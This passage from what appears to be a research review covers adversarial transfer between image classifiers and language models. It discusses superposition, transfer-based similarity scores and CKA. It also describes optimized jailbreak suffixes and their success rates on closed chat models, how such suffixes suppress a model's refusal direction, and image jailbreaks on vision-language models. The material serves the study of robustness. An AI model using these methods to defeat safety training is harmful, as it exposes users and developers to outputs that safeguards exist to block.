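*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) argues that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. It lists transfer among the things superposition could explain, but its experiments concern vulnerability, not transfer.

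In toy networks that represented 100 features in 20 dimensions, making the features rarer increased superposition, and vulnerability to adversarial examples generally rose with it. Conversely, adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension, and one ordinary network had about twice as much interference between features as a robust one.

In ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness affects superposition, because nobody has a way to set the amount of superposition in a real network. They measured it indirectly with *sparse autoencoders*, separate networks trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of active features. The autoencoders rebuilt the activations of robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. That inference is plausible but uncertain, because activations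 that vary in fewer ways would also be easier to rebuild, whether or not the features overlap.

They also found that a multi-step attack on an image increased the number of active features in the network's last stage from about 126 to 351. An attack that works by pushing many overlapping features at once should have this effect. A one-step attack barely changed the number in that stage.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) got a more complicated result in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They also used sparse autoencoders, but to estimate how many neurons a layer would need to carry its features without interference. Adversarial training tended to lower this number when the task was hard for the size of the network and raise it when the network had capacity to spare. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number fell by up to half in early layers and rose by up to four times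 in deep ones, even though the training made the network more robust.

This contradicts the simple claim that networks become robust by giving up superposition, but how the features overlap may still matter. Gorton and Lewis noticed that their robust toy networks withstood attacks better than the amount of superposition would predict, and they suspect that some patterns of overlap make a network less vulnerable than others. If so, a network could add features and still become harder to attack. Both studies depend on how well the autoencoders recover the real features, which is uncertain.

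In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network discard its non-robust features, so it has fewer features to pack into its dimensions. Elimadi gave toy networks 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. Adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every level of sparsity tested, while ordinarily trained networks kept all 100 features at the two highest levels. The set-up made this outcome likely, though, because the weak features never exceeded 0.2 and the attack could change an input by roughly five to seven times that much.

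Reduced interference might also explain why attacks made on slightly robust networks transfer so well, if light adversarial training removes feature overlaps that exist in only one network. None of these studies tested this idea.

### Vulnerability without superposition

Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, not that it is the only cause. They built the superposition into their networks and knew which features to look for, while real networks have unknown features interfering across many layers. They also warn that more constrained attacks, such as universal perturbations and jailbreaks, may be unable to activate the combination of features that interference requires.

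A 2025 preprint by Stevinson and colleagues includes networks that are vulnerable without superposition. The networks were trained to add two whole numbers modulo 113. They represent each number by its sines and cosines at about seven frequencies, along directions at right angles to one another. An attacker can still fool them by mixing small amounts of other numbers into the input, which distorts the sines and cosines. Stevinson and colleagues built such an attack by hand from waves at the network's own frequencies. On the sum 0 + 0, it needed a perturbation of length 0.22, compared with 0.17 for a gradient attack and 6.20 for changing every entry by the same amount.

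Networks trained from different random starting weights can learn different frequencies, and no attacks transferred between networks whose frequencies differed. The failed transfers revealed an internal difference that didn't show in the networks' answers to valid inputs, and the frequencies confirmed it.

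## Transfer rate as a measure of similarity between networks

In the modular addition task, failed transfer revealed internal differences between networks that gave similar answers, so the transfer rate might work as a general measure of how similar two networks are. Some researchers have used it that way, and others have tried to predict transfer rates from the similarity of the networks' activations.

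### Similar outputs and similar activations

In the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) distinguish two kinds of similarity. *Functional similarity* compares the outputs that two networks give for the same inputs, while *representational similarity* compares their activations in some layer. If the outputs differ substantially, the activations must differ in at least one layer, unless the final classification layers explain the whole difference. But two networks can reach similar outputs through very different activations. They conclude that one can't generally expect functional and representational similarity scores to correlate.

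The transfer rate is a functional measure. As Katzir and Elovici (2021) point out in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, whether an altered image fools the target depends only on where the target's decision boundaries lie relative to that image and the original. The transfer rate differs from a comparison of answers on a test set in its choice of inputs. Good classifiers agree on most photographs because most are easy, but unfamiliar inputs tend to reveal their differences.

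The usual measure of representational similarity is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced for this purpose in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. Show both networks the same images. Put the activations of a layer of the first network in a table X, with one row per image and one column per neuron, and those of a layer of the second network in a table Y. Subtract each column's average from its entries. Then

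CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ )

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The numerator measures how strongly every neuron in one layer varies together with every neuron in the other. It also has a second interpretation, because one gets the same number by computing how similar each pair of images is within each network and then comparing the two sets of similarities. CKA is therefore high when images that are close together in one network are also close together in the other.

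CKA ignores the order of the neurons, any rotation or reflection of the activations, and their overall scale, but it does change when the activations are stretched more in some directions than in others. Kornblith and colleagues designed it this way because, as they proved, a score that ignores every reversible linear change cannot tell layers apart once the layers have at least as many neurons as there are images.

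Two examples show how CKA and transfer can differ as measures of similarity. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated neurons that vary equally across the images, and a second network has the same two neurons, but the first is ten times as strong. The second network's next layer can compensate with smaller weights on that neuron, so the two networks may compute the same function, in which case every attack transfers. Their CKA is only 0.71. In the second example, two networks share a strong neuron, and each also has a neuron one tenth as strong that is unrelated to anything in the other network. Their CKA is 0.9999, but an attack that works through one network's weak neuron may do nothing to the other network.

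*Contravariance Theory* (2026) makes the first point in general form, showing that CKA can be low for networks whose essential features match exactly, because scaling, duplicated neurons and redundant features all affect it. *Internal Representations of Vision Models Through the Lens of Frames* (2022) addresses the second with frame CKA, a variant that picks up small-scale properties of the representations that ordinary CKA tends to miss. Measured this way, networks of different designs became more alike as their adversarial training got stronger, which Jones, Springer and colleagues had needed inverted images to see.

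### Scoring 69 classifiers by transfer

Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022) turned transfer into a similarity score in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*. To compare networks A and B, they took images that both classify correctly, built attacks on each network and tried them on the other. Their score, Similarity by Attack Transferability (SAT), is

SAT(A, B) = log( max( c, 100 × (r_AB + r_BA) / 2 ) )

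Here r_AB is the share of attacks built on A that fool B, r_BA is the share built on B that fool A, and c is a tiny number that keeps the logarithm defined when nothing transfers. If every attack transfers, the score is log 100, or about 4.61.

They applied the score to 69 ImageNet classifiers with accuracies between 79% and 83% and left out networks trained on extra data, so that differences in accuracy or training images would not drive the results. The attacks took 50 gradient steps and could change each pixel value by at most 8/255. For comparison, they scored groups of networks that shared a design, either ResNet-50 or a small vision transformer called ViT-S, but differed in training. The table gives the average scores, with the equivalent transfer rates in brackets.

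| What differed between the networks | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 4.23 (69%) | 4.21 (67%) |
| Settings such as the learning rate | 4.05 (57%) | 4.22 (68%) |
| Training method | 3.27 (26%) | 3.44 (31%) |

Across all 69 designs, the average score was 2.73, which corresponds to a rate of about 15%. Because Hwang and colleagues averaged logarithms, these percentages are geometric means, which are lower than ordinary averages when the rates vary. The geometric mean of 10% and 90%, for example, is 30%, while their ordinary average is 50%.

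Attacks transferred between the 69 classifiers less than a quarter as often as between the retrained ResNet-50s. All 69 were trained on ImageNet, so shared training data is not enough to produce the higher rate. This is the broadest evidence so far that transfer varies greatly between networks even when the dataset stays the same.

In Hwang and colleagues' results, training method matters at least as much as architecture, although they emphasize architecture. Changing only the training method lowers the ResNet-50 score by 0.96 on the logarithmic scale, almost two thirds of the drop from 4.23 to 2.73. For ViT-S, the share is about half. The 69 classifiers differed in training method and design, so the 15% reflects both.

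These training methods included different ways of altering the training photographs, such as blending two together, and some of the ViT-S networks had first learned without labels. So although the dataset was the same, the networks did not all learn from the same images and labels. Two of the 22 ResNet-50s in that comparison had also used a huge collection of additional images. The data account could therefore still explain part of the drop, though it would be harder to explain the differences between designs that way.

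To see which designs are similar, Hwang and colleagues sorted the 69 networks into ten groups, a number they chose themselves. One group contained ten variants of ResNet and two other convolutional networks. Another contained vision transformers and two networks that lack attention layers but also begin by cutting the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network, was grouped with Swin-T and other networks that mostly start from patches of four by four pixels. When the researchers fitted a model to predict the score from 13 design components, the basic type of network mattered most, and the first layer mattered about as much as components such as the activation function.

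The importance of the first layer fits the idea that small perturbations take effect early, before the network builds complex features. But some of the grouping may come from the test procedure. When two networks took images of different sizes, Hwang and colleagues resized the attacked image, which can weaken a perturbation that depends on exact pixels. Six of the ten groups have a particular image size among their five most typical traits.

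### Checking the score without a correct answer

Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no ground truth for checking their score, because nobody knows the true similarity of two networks. They instead tested whether the score predicts how well networks perform as an ensemble. Averaging the outputs of several networks usually reduces errors, and it should reduce them more if the networks make different mistakes.

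They combined the 69 networks in all 2,346 possible pairs and measured how far each pair's error rate fell below the average of its two members. The correlation between this gain and SAT was −0.32, so pairs tended to gain more when fewer attacks transferred between the two networks. With so many pairs, the correlation is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the gains.

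The practical benefit was small too. Ensembles of five networks from a single group reduced errors by 12.58%, compared with 14.11% when every network came from a different group and 14.01% when the five were picked at random from all 69. The score helps identify networks that are too alike, but random choice usually avoids combining those anyway. Still, transfer captures something that a list of each network's components doesn't, because mixing groups based on those lists brought no consistent gain. On a sample of eight networks, SAT also predicted the gains better than scores based on boundary distances.

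This test can only validate SAT as a functional measure, because the gain from an ensemble depends on the networks' predictions on ordinary photographs. Checking whether SAT reflects internal similarity requires comparing it, or the transfer rate itself, with a measure such as CKA.

### CKA and transfer in convolutional networks

In *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, Klause and Bunzel (2025) used 20 convolutional networks from a standard software library and 14 attacks, counting targeted and untargeted versions separately. The CKA similarity scores of the network pairs ranged from 0.32 to 0.57, with a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.05.

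For each attack and each source network, Klause and Bunzel compared the CKA scores with the success rates on the other networks, using four correlation measures. No attack showed a consistent relationship across the source networks. AlexNet, the VGG networks and the DenseNets showed hints of one, but the ResNets and RegNets showed none. Some coefficients for AlexNet exceeded 0.8, but the success rates behind them differed by only 7 percentage points, and Klause and Bunzel attributed those correlations to the small differences in the data. The most similar pair by CKA, SqueezeNet and MNASNet, had one of the lowest transfer rates.

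The narrow range of CKA makes this null result weak evidence against a relationship. Suppose that, in a more varied collection of networks, CKA had a standard deviation of 0.15 and a correlation of 0.6 with transfer. Among pairs whose CKA had a standard deviation of only 0.05, the expected correlation would be about 0.24. Each source network had just 19 targets, and with 19 points a correlation has to exceed about 0.46 to be significant at the 5% level, so Klause and Bunzel could easily have missed a real relationship. They tested 280 combinations of attack and source network, and about 14 of those would be expected to pass that threshold by chance.

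The CKA range is narrow partly because Klause and Bunzel computed the score for a whole network by averaging over all pairs of layers, including early layers paired with late ones. Single pairs of layers scored anywhere from 0.02 to 0.99. They therefore tried a second score that uses only layers at roughly the same relative depth. Its range was wider, from 0.40 to 0.75, but its relationship with transfer was no clearer.

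The success rates barely varied either. For ten of the 14 attacks, the average success rate on other networks was between 89% and 94%, with a standard deviation of 3 to 6 points. These figures are hard to interpret, because the same attacks fooled the networks they were built on less often, about 87% of the time. Untargeted gradient attacks with many steps also transferred less often (46%) than targeted ones (75%), though untargeted attacks usually transfer more often. Klause and Bunzel don't define what counts as a success, and some of the rates may include errors that the attacks did not cause.

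They got much better results with a decision tree, which can find irregular patterns that a correlation misses. The tree predicted the success rate from the CKA score and the number of layers in each network. The table shows how often its predictions for held-out pairs were within one percentage point of the true rate. Black-box attacks use only a network's answers, and Carlini–Wagner attacks search for the smallest change to an input that fools the network.

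| Attacks | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | 73.7% | 96.1% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 71.1% | 91.5% |
| One-step gradient | 3.3% | 27.6% |
| Multi-step | 6.8% | 6.3% |
| All attacks | 3.6% | 8.1% |

The high figures don't show that similarity predicts transfer, because the tree could have learned how easy each target is to fool without using CKA. The number of layers largely identifies a network, and the same networks appeared in the training and held-out pairs. A fairer test would hold out whole networks and compare trees with and without the CKA scores. For all attacks together, the tree's squared error was larger than it would have been if the tree had always predicted the average rate.

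Cox and Bunzel (2025) used these results in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* to propose a way to estimate a classifier's risk. A company can't test its classifier against every possible source network, so they recommend choosing some sources with high CKA and some with low CKA, then estimating the overall risk by regression. They suggest thresholds of about 0.55 and 0.35, taken from the range that Klause and Bunzel found. Each is two standard deviations from the average. If the scores follow a bell curve, only about four of the 190 pairs would count as highly similar and four as highly dissimilar, so most networks would have no suitable source among the other 19.

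The proposal assumes that networks with similar representations share more weaknesses, and Cox and Bunzel ran no new experiment to test this, though testing against varied sources is sensible either way. The relationship may also depend on which networks one compares. Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) found in *AnchorRep* that, for language models, the correlation between CKA and transfer was +0.91 within model families and −0.34 between them.

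### What else changes the transfer rate

Even as a purely functional measure, the transfer rate depends on much besides similarity. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* lists gradient alignment, the variability of the source's loss, and the size of the target's gradients as factors. Only gradient alignment describes how the two networks resemble each other.

A network with large gradients is easy to fool with attacks built on any model, so a high transfer rate can reflect a weak target rather than a similar one. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) confirmed that attacks transfer better to targets with larger gradients, regardless of how they were made. Katzir and Elovici built attacks on a convolutional network trained on MNIST and tested them on 100 networks with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. On average, 8% of the attacks worked on these networks,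 while 74% worked on 100 random forests. If transfer rate measured similarity, the original network would be far more like a random forest than like a retrained copy of itself.

**Perturbation size.** A generous budget lets attacks cross many boundaries, which hides differences between targets. Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023), in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, therefore recommend measuring the size of the change an attack needs, and comparing it with the sizes that two other attacks need on the same target:

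T = (d_query − d_transfer) / (d_query − d_direct)

Here d_transfer is the average change needed when the direction comes from the source network, d_direct is the change needed by an attack built on the target, and d_query is the change needed by an attack that uses no source network and only queries the target for labels. T is 1 if the source's direction works as well as the target's own, 0 if it works only as well as the query attack, and negative if it works worse than that.

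Maho and colleagues compared 48 ImageNet networks and found that T was below zero on average when they excluded sources with a design similar to the target's. Even the best source for each target scored below 0.5. So attacks can transfer at a high rate under a fixed budget even when their directions suit the target badly. T corrects for how weak the target is but not for how good the source is. One small transformer was a good source against any target, and the convolutional network DPN68b was always a bad one.

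In their study of slightly robust sources, Zhang and colleagues found that the source's smoothness matters more for transfer as the perturbation grows, because alignment at the original image has to hold over a longer distance. Transfer with large perturbations may therefore reflect the source's smoothness more than its resemblance to the target.

Adversarial examples often transfer better from one network to another than in the reverse direction, although a measure of similarity should be the same both ways. SAT removes this asymmetry by averaging the two rates, so a score equivalent to 50% could come from two rates of 50% or from rates of 95% and 5%. Hwang and colleagues found that scores based on only one direction had a correlation of 0.82 with the full score, which leaves about a third of the variation unexplained.

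The measured transfer rate depends on the attack, so *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021) tried three attacks on every pair of networks and reported the highest rate. Hwang and colleagues found that the choice of attack was less of a problem for ranking pairs. On eight networks, scores from their usual attack correlated at 0.98 with scores from AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks. But their networks were all ordinary ones of similar accuracy. In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, which included an adversarially trained network, changing the attack reversed the order of the targets.

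Transfer rates are hard to interpret for adversarially trained networks, because an attack that often fails on its source network is unlikely to fool another. Five such ResNet-18s had an average SAT of 3.15, or about 23%. Judged by that figure, they would be much less alike than ordinary networks that differ only in their starting weights. But comparisons of representations found robust networks more alike than ordinary ones, at least when they were trained with the same method. The low SAT may reflect the attack's weakness as well as real differences between the five training methods.

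**Random variation in training.** Finally, the rate depends on which copy of a network the attacker uses. Katzir and Elovici trained 102 VGG19 networks on CIFAR-10 with the same design and data, varying only the starting weights. They used two as sources and 100 as targets. For each of 100 images, they built 100 attacks on each source and paired each attack on one source with an attack on the other that had matching settings. They then checked how often both attacks in a pair had the same outcome.

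| Attacks counted | Targeted | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|
| All | 82% | 80% |
| Only those that fooled at least one target from at least one source | 14% | 27% |

Much of the high agreement in the upper row comes from attacks that failed from both sources. Two unrelated sources whose attacks each succeed 10% of the time would still agree on 82% of outcomes. Among attacks that succeeded from at least one source, switching the source usually changed the result, even though the two networks differed only in their starting weights.

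The attack's design contributed to this. The attack follows the source model's decision boundary and stops very close to it, so a slight difference in the target's boundary is enough to make the attack fail. For the same reason, Szegedy and colleagues' minimal perturbations on MNIST rarely transferred. When larger perturbations were allowed, adversarial examples made on one of Hwang and colleagues' retrained ResNet-50s fooled another about 69% of the time.

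The low agreement also concerns individual attacks, while a transfer rate averages over thousands of them and can be much steadier. For one pair of networks, Hwang and colleagues found that the rate varied by only 0.77 percentage points (one standard deviation) between samples of 5,000 images. That figure doesn't include variation between training runs. Katzir and Elovici found noticeable differences between their two sources even when they averaged each attack's success over all 100 targets. Hwang and colleagues had only one trained copy of each of the 69 designs, so some of the smaller differences in their scores may come from those copies rather than the designs.

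## Jailbreak suffixes that work on closed language models

For chat models, the closest counterpart to an adversarial image is a jailbreak found by automated search. One kind, the *optimized suffix*, is a short, usually nonsensical string that the attacker adds to the end of a request the model would normally refuse. Unlike a faint change to an image, the suffix is easy to see, but it leaves the original request unchanged.

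In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used the gradients of openly available models to search for a single suffix that made the models likely to begin their replies to many harmful requests by agreeing. They then tried suffixes found this way on *closed* models, which outsiders can use only through a company's service.

### Success rates in 2023

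The source models were Vicuna and Guanaco, two chat models fine-tuned from Meta's LLaMA. Zou and colleagues built two suffixes on two sizes of Vicuna, built a third on two sizes each of Vicuna and Guanaco, and made a fourth by joining suffixes. The table shows how often each closed model complied with 388 new requests.

| Suffix added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
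|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Better of the two built on Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| Built on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of the four | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

In the last row, the attacker gets four attempts at each request, so the figures overstate what one suffix can do. The PaLM 2 figures overstate it further, because Zou and colleagues generated eight replies per attempt and counted a success if any of them complied. If all requests were equally hard and the replies were independent, the 36.1% in the third row would correspond to about 5% per reply.

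Claude 2 complied with about eight of the 388 requests, even after four attempts. Zou and colleagues suspected that a content filter in Claude's chat interface had lowered the success rates, so the figures may reflect the filter as well as the model.

The table doesn't include random text of the same length as the suffixes, the equivalent of random noise on an image. A simple handwritten instruction in place of the suffix raised compliance only to 5.7% for GPT-3.5 and 13.1% for GPT-4, and left the other three models at zero, so the search for suffixes did contribute something. The suffixes also worked on models that divide text into different tokens (the units, often parts of words, that a model reads), so the weakness can't depend on one particular vocabulary.

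These rates describe models from 2023. Zou and colleagues informed the companies before publishing and expected the published examples to stop working.

Studies from 2025 and 2026 found very uneven transfer between open models. Wertheizer and colleagues report that suffixes built on other open models jailbroke an undefended Mistral-7B in 36% of attempts. On a second set of requests, the rate was 11.8% for Mistral-7B and 5.3% across five models. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) moved text suffixes between open models that accept both images and text, and success rates ranged from 0% to 100%. None of these figures applies to the closed models of 2026, though Gupta and colleagues describe jailbreaks in general as a major vulnerability of the most advanced systems.

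### Training on ChatGPT's answers

The Vicuna suffixes worked best on OpenAI's two models. Vicuna's developers fine-tuned it on ChatGPT answers from GPT-3.5, which makes it partly a distilled copy of that model. Zou and colleagues noted that attacks on image classifiers often transfer much better between distilled models than between independent ones. Papernot and colleagues relied on the same effect to attack Amazon's and Google's classifiers. If distillation also explains the high success rates here, those rates are poor evidence about what independently trained models have in common.

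The success rates only partly fit this explanation. As expected, the Vicuna suffixes worked far more often on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 than on either Claude model. But they worked nearly as often on PaLM 2, at least with eight replies per attempt. The suffix built on both Vicuna and Guanaco worked more often on Claude 1 than on GPT-4. Zou and colleagues raised the concern about ChatGPT data only for Vicuna.

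Results from one suffix are not very reliable, though. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) repeated part of the work with three suffixes built in the same way on Vicuna-7B. The suffixes' success rates on new requests to Vicuna-7B itself averaged 75.8%, with a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points.

Zou and colleagues proposed testing the distillation explanation directly by distilling other closed models and checking whether attacks on the copies work better on the originals. They report that a suffix built on LLaMA models fine-tuned on Claude's answers had the highest average success on a group of closed models. The average doesn't show whether the gain came from the Claude models, as the explanation requires, or from the others.

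One result from Meade and colleagues counts against a simple version of the explanation. They fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on conversations that included answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat, the version with safety training. The copy learned to refuse, and gave harmful answers to an average of only 0.2% of direct requests. But suffixes built on a wide range of models, including this copy, almost never worked on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Imitating a model's answers is not enough to make attacks transfer to it. The original may be too robust for a shared weakness to show, which controlled distillation experiments can examine more closely.

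### Suffixes that fail to transfer

In their main experiment, Meade and colleagues built suffixes using the same combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco as Zou and colleagues, and tested them on 13 open models. They measured how much each suffix increased the share of harmful answers, so that a model didn't count as vulnerable just because it complied without the suffix.

The result depended on the target's safety training. The developers of Llama 2, Gemma and Starling had used *preference training*, which teaches a model to favour answers that raters prefer. The other models had no such safety training, and several had learned to refuse only by imitating example answers. The suffixes worked on some of these, but the average increase in harmful answers was zero for Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B and one version of Starling.

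Building the suffixes on preference-trained models didn't help them transfer. Meade and colleagues tried six single models and three pairs as sources, and none produced suffixes that transferred consistently. Suffixes didn't transfer reliably even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2.

These failures are weaker evidence of internal differences than they seem, because many of the suffixes also failed on the models they were built on. Suffixes built on Llama-2-13B raised that model's rate of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average. As with adversarially trained image classifiers, when an attack barely works on its source model, its failure on another model is little evidence that the other model lacks the weakness.

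Meade and colleagues say their results don't contradict those of Zou and colleagues. Meade's group reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4, and warns that OpenAI may have changed its models in the meantime. The group also accepts that some suffixes may transfer to preference-trained models, and claims only that the search doesn't find them reliably.

GPT-3.5 is an exception to the pattern because it also had preference training. Its connection with Vicuna could explain why the suffixes still worked on it, but GPT-3.5 may also have been less robust than Llama 2 for other reasons.

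Many suffixes are universal in the same sense as image perturbations, since those that worked on models trained only on example answers usually also worked on new requests about quite different subjects. But Meade and colleagues' evidence is against the stronger claim that one suffix can be expected to work on most models. The version of their paper published in 2025, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, no longer uses "universal" in its title or abstract and calls the suffixes "not consistently transferable".

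### The refusal direction

Researchers can also look for the cause of a successful suffix inside the model. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They recorded each model's activations for harmful and harmless requests, then subtracted one average from the other:

r = (average activation for harmful requests) − (average activation for harmless requests)

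They computed this difference at every layer and at several positions in the text, and kept the one that best controlled refusal. When they removed the part of the activations along r, the models answered many harmful requests they would normally refuse. When they added r, the models refused harmless requests, such as one for the physical benefits of yoga. Arditi and colleagues call r the *refusal direction*. It is an internal feature in the strict sense, because removing or adding it changes whether the models refuse.

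They then examined one optimized suffix on the smallest model, Qwen 1.8B, using 128 harmful requests. The model's activations at the end of the input were strongly aligned with the refusal direction, both for the requests alone and with a random suffix of the same length. With the optimized suffix, the alignment fell to about the level for harmless requests.

Part of the cause was a shift in attention. A language model's attention heads bring information forward from earlier text. The eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally attended to the request, but with the optimized suffix they attended to the suffix instead and contributed much less to refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that they analyzed only one suffix and one model, and they didn't test whether the suffix transferred.

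### What predicts success

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) tested the mechanism on a much larger scale in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. They built 10,000 suffixes on each of four open models and tried each suffix on requests it wasn't built for, which gave 990,000 suffix-request pairs per model. Most of the study therefore concerns transfer between requests within one model.

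They measured three quantities:

- The *refusal connectivity* of a request is a · r, where a is the model's activation for the request without a suffix. It measures how strongly the request activates the refusal direction.
- The *suffix push* is a · r − a′ · r, where a′ is the activation after adding the suffix. It measures how far the suffix moves the model away from refusal.
- The *orthogonal shift* is the length of the part of the change from a to a′ that is at right angles to r.

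The table converts their results into changes in odds. A value of 2 means the odds of a successful jailbreak double when the quantity rises by one standard deviation and the other two are at their averages. A value below 1 means the odds fall. The last column gives the estimated share of the variation in success that the three quantities together explain.

| Model | Suffix push | Refusal connectivity | Orthogonal shift | Variation explained |
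|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (3B) | 21 | 0.28 | 1.3 | 69% |
| Vicuna (13B) | 32 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 37 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 59% |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 2.9 | No clear effect | 1.7 | 19% |
| Llama 3.2 suffixes tried on Qwen 2.5 | 3.8 | 0.28 | 1.7 | 35% |

Suffix push was the best predictor in every model except Vicuna, where refusal connectivity mattered more. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one explained at most 5% of the variation.

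The effects of push and connectivity may have a single cause. The alignment with refusal that remains after adding a suffix equals the connectivity minus the push. If success depended mainly on this remaining alignment, a larger push would help and a higher connectivity would hurt, as Ball and colleagues found in three of the four models. In Llama 3.2, the three quantities explained only 19%, so success must also depend heavily on something else.

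Attempts to change the outcome had smaller effects. When Ball and colleagues reworded requests, the ones that became more aligned with refusal were harder to jailbreak, but the correlations were only −0.08 for Qwen and −0.18 for Llama 3.2. When they changed the search to favour a larger push, success on Llama 3.2 rose from 1.38% to 2.14% at best, and it fell below 1.38% when they emphasized the push too strongly. A larger push may therefore be partly a sign that a suffix works, and not only the reason it works.

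The study included only one pair of different models. Suffixes built on Llama 3.2 transferred to Qwen 2.5 much better than Qwen's transferred to Llama, where there were too few successes to show any significant effect. The pattern for transfer from Llama to Qwen resembled the one for Qwen's own suffixes, which suggests that Ball and colleagues measured the push in Qwen, the target.

If so, the result shows that a transferred suffix tends to work when it suppresses the target's refusal direction, which is almost inevitable if the target's refusals depend on that direction. It would be more informative to know whether suffixes that suppress the source model's refusal direction more strongly also suppress the target's more strongly, because that would connect the two directions.

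### Whether the models share a refusal feature

Finding a refusal direction in many models doesn't establish that they share one feature. The method subtracts a model's average activations on harmless requests from its average activations on harmful ones, so it will produce a direction in any model that treats the two differently. It is more surprising that this direction controls refusal in all 13 models, but similar safety training might produce that result in each model separately. Arditi and colleagues say that the meaning of these directions is unclear and that they may represent "harm" or "danger". One model's direction could represent something different from another's.

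Having such a direction is also not enough for transfer. Arditi and colleagues found one in both the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2, but Meade and colleagues' suffixes did not transfer reliably between these two models.

A single direction may be too simple an explanation of refusal, even within one model. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and a model could still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak had stopped it from refusing. If suffixes mostly suppress refusal and leave the representation of harm intact, the weakness lies in what safety training added, and models would likely share it because their safety training was similar.

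*Recoverable but Unused* (2026) tested refusal directions across writing systems. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing the direction found with Arabic requests stopped 51% of refusals in English. But removing the English direction stopped at most 2% of refusals for requests in leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits and symbols. A direction that doesn't always carry over between two ways of writing the same request in one model may not carry over between models either.

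Suffixes might also transfer without any shared refusal feature. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) found that, inside GPT-2, optimized strings lay close to the harmful text used to build them. The paper suggests that the model responds to such a string as if it were meaningful text. Zou and colleagues noticed that one of their suffixes contained a readable instruction matching the goal of their search. Models trained on similar text would respond to such content in similar ways. Zou and colleagues also cite earlier work in which optimized strings transferred from a small GPT-2 to a larger one, even though GPT-2 had no safety training to teach it to refuse.

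A shared feature and similar training are compatible explanations, since the universality hypothesis predicts that similar training leads to the same features. To test for a shared feature, researchers could align two models' activation spaces using only harmless text, then map one model's refusal direction into the other. The models would share the feature, at least up to a rotation, if removing the mapped direction stopped the second model from refusing and suffixes that transferred shifted each model's activations along its version of the direction. Repeating the test on models with different safety training would show how much the match depends on that training.

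## Image jailbreaks that do not transfer, and attacks on internal activations

Many chat models accept images as well as text. In a common design for such a *vision-language model*, a vision encoder turns the image into vectors, and a small network called the *projector* converts these into vectors that a language model can process alongside the text. To jailbreak the model, an attacker can optimize the image instead of the words. These jailbreak images mostly don't transfer between models, even though adversarial images often transfer between classifiers and text suffixes sometimes transfer between language models.

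### More than 40 models

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested over 40 open models that combined various vision encoders and language models. They optimized images to make a model answer many different harmful requests, and had another language model rate how harmful and useful the answers were. Images optimized on a single model always jailbroke that model but showed little or no transfer to any other. This was true whether or not the two models shared a vision encoder or a language model, and whether or not the language model had received safety training.

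Liu and colleagues had found that their attacks transferred better when they targeted several image classifiers at once, so Schaeffer and colleagues optimized jailbreak images against three groups of eight models. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group and none outside it. Jailbreaking eight models took about as many optimization steps as jailbreaking one.

Image jailbreaks transferred only between near-copies. Four models started from the same vision encoder, language model and random projector weights, and three of them then trained on extra data. An image built on the fourth raised the others' harmfulness rating from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. The rating on the fourth model itself was about 87.5%. Images also transferred partially to later versions of the same model, but the effect faded with further training. After three passes through the data instead of one, the rating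 was about 40%, not far above the 30% without an attack. When the attacker used eight near-copies of the target, transfer was almost complete.

The image jailbreaks still did not transfer to one near-copy. Its projector was first trained alone and then together with the language model, whereas in the others, both were trained together from the start. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this amounts to starting the projector from different weights, and they suspect that the way image information enters the language model is critical. This result is a good clue, but it comes from a single model.

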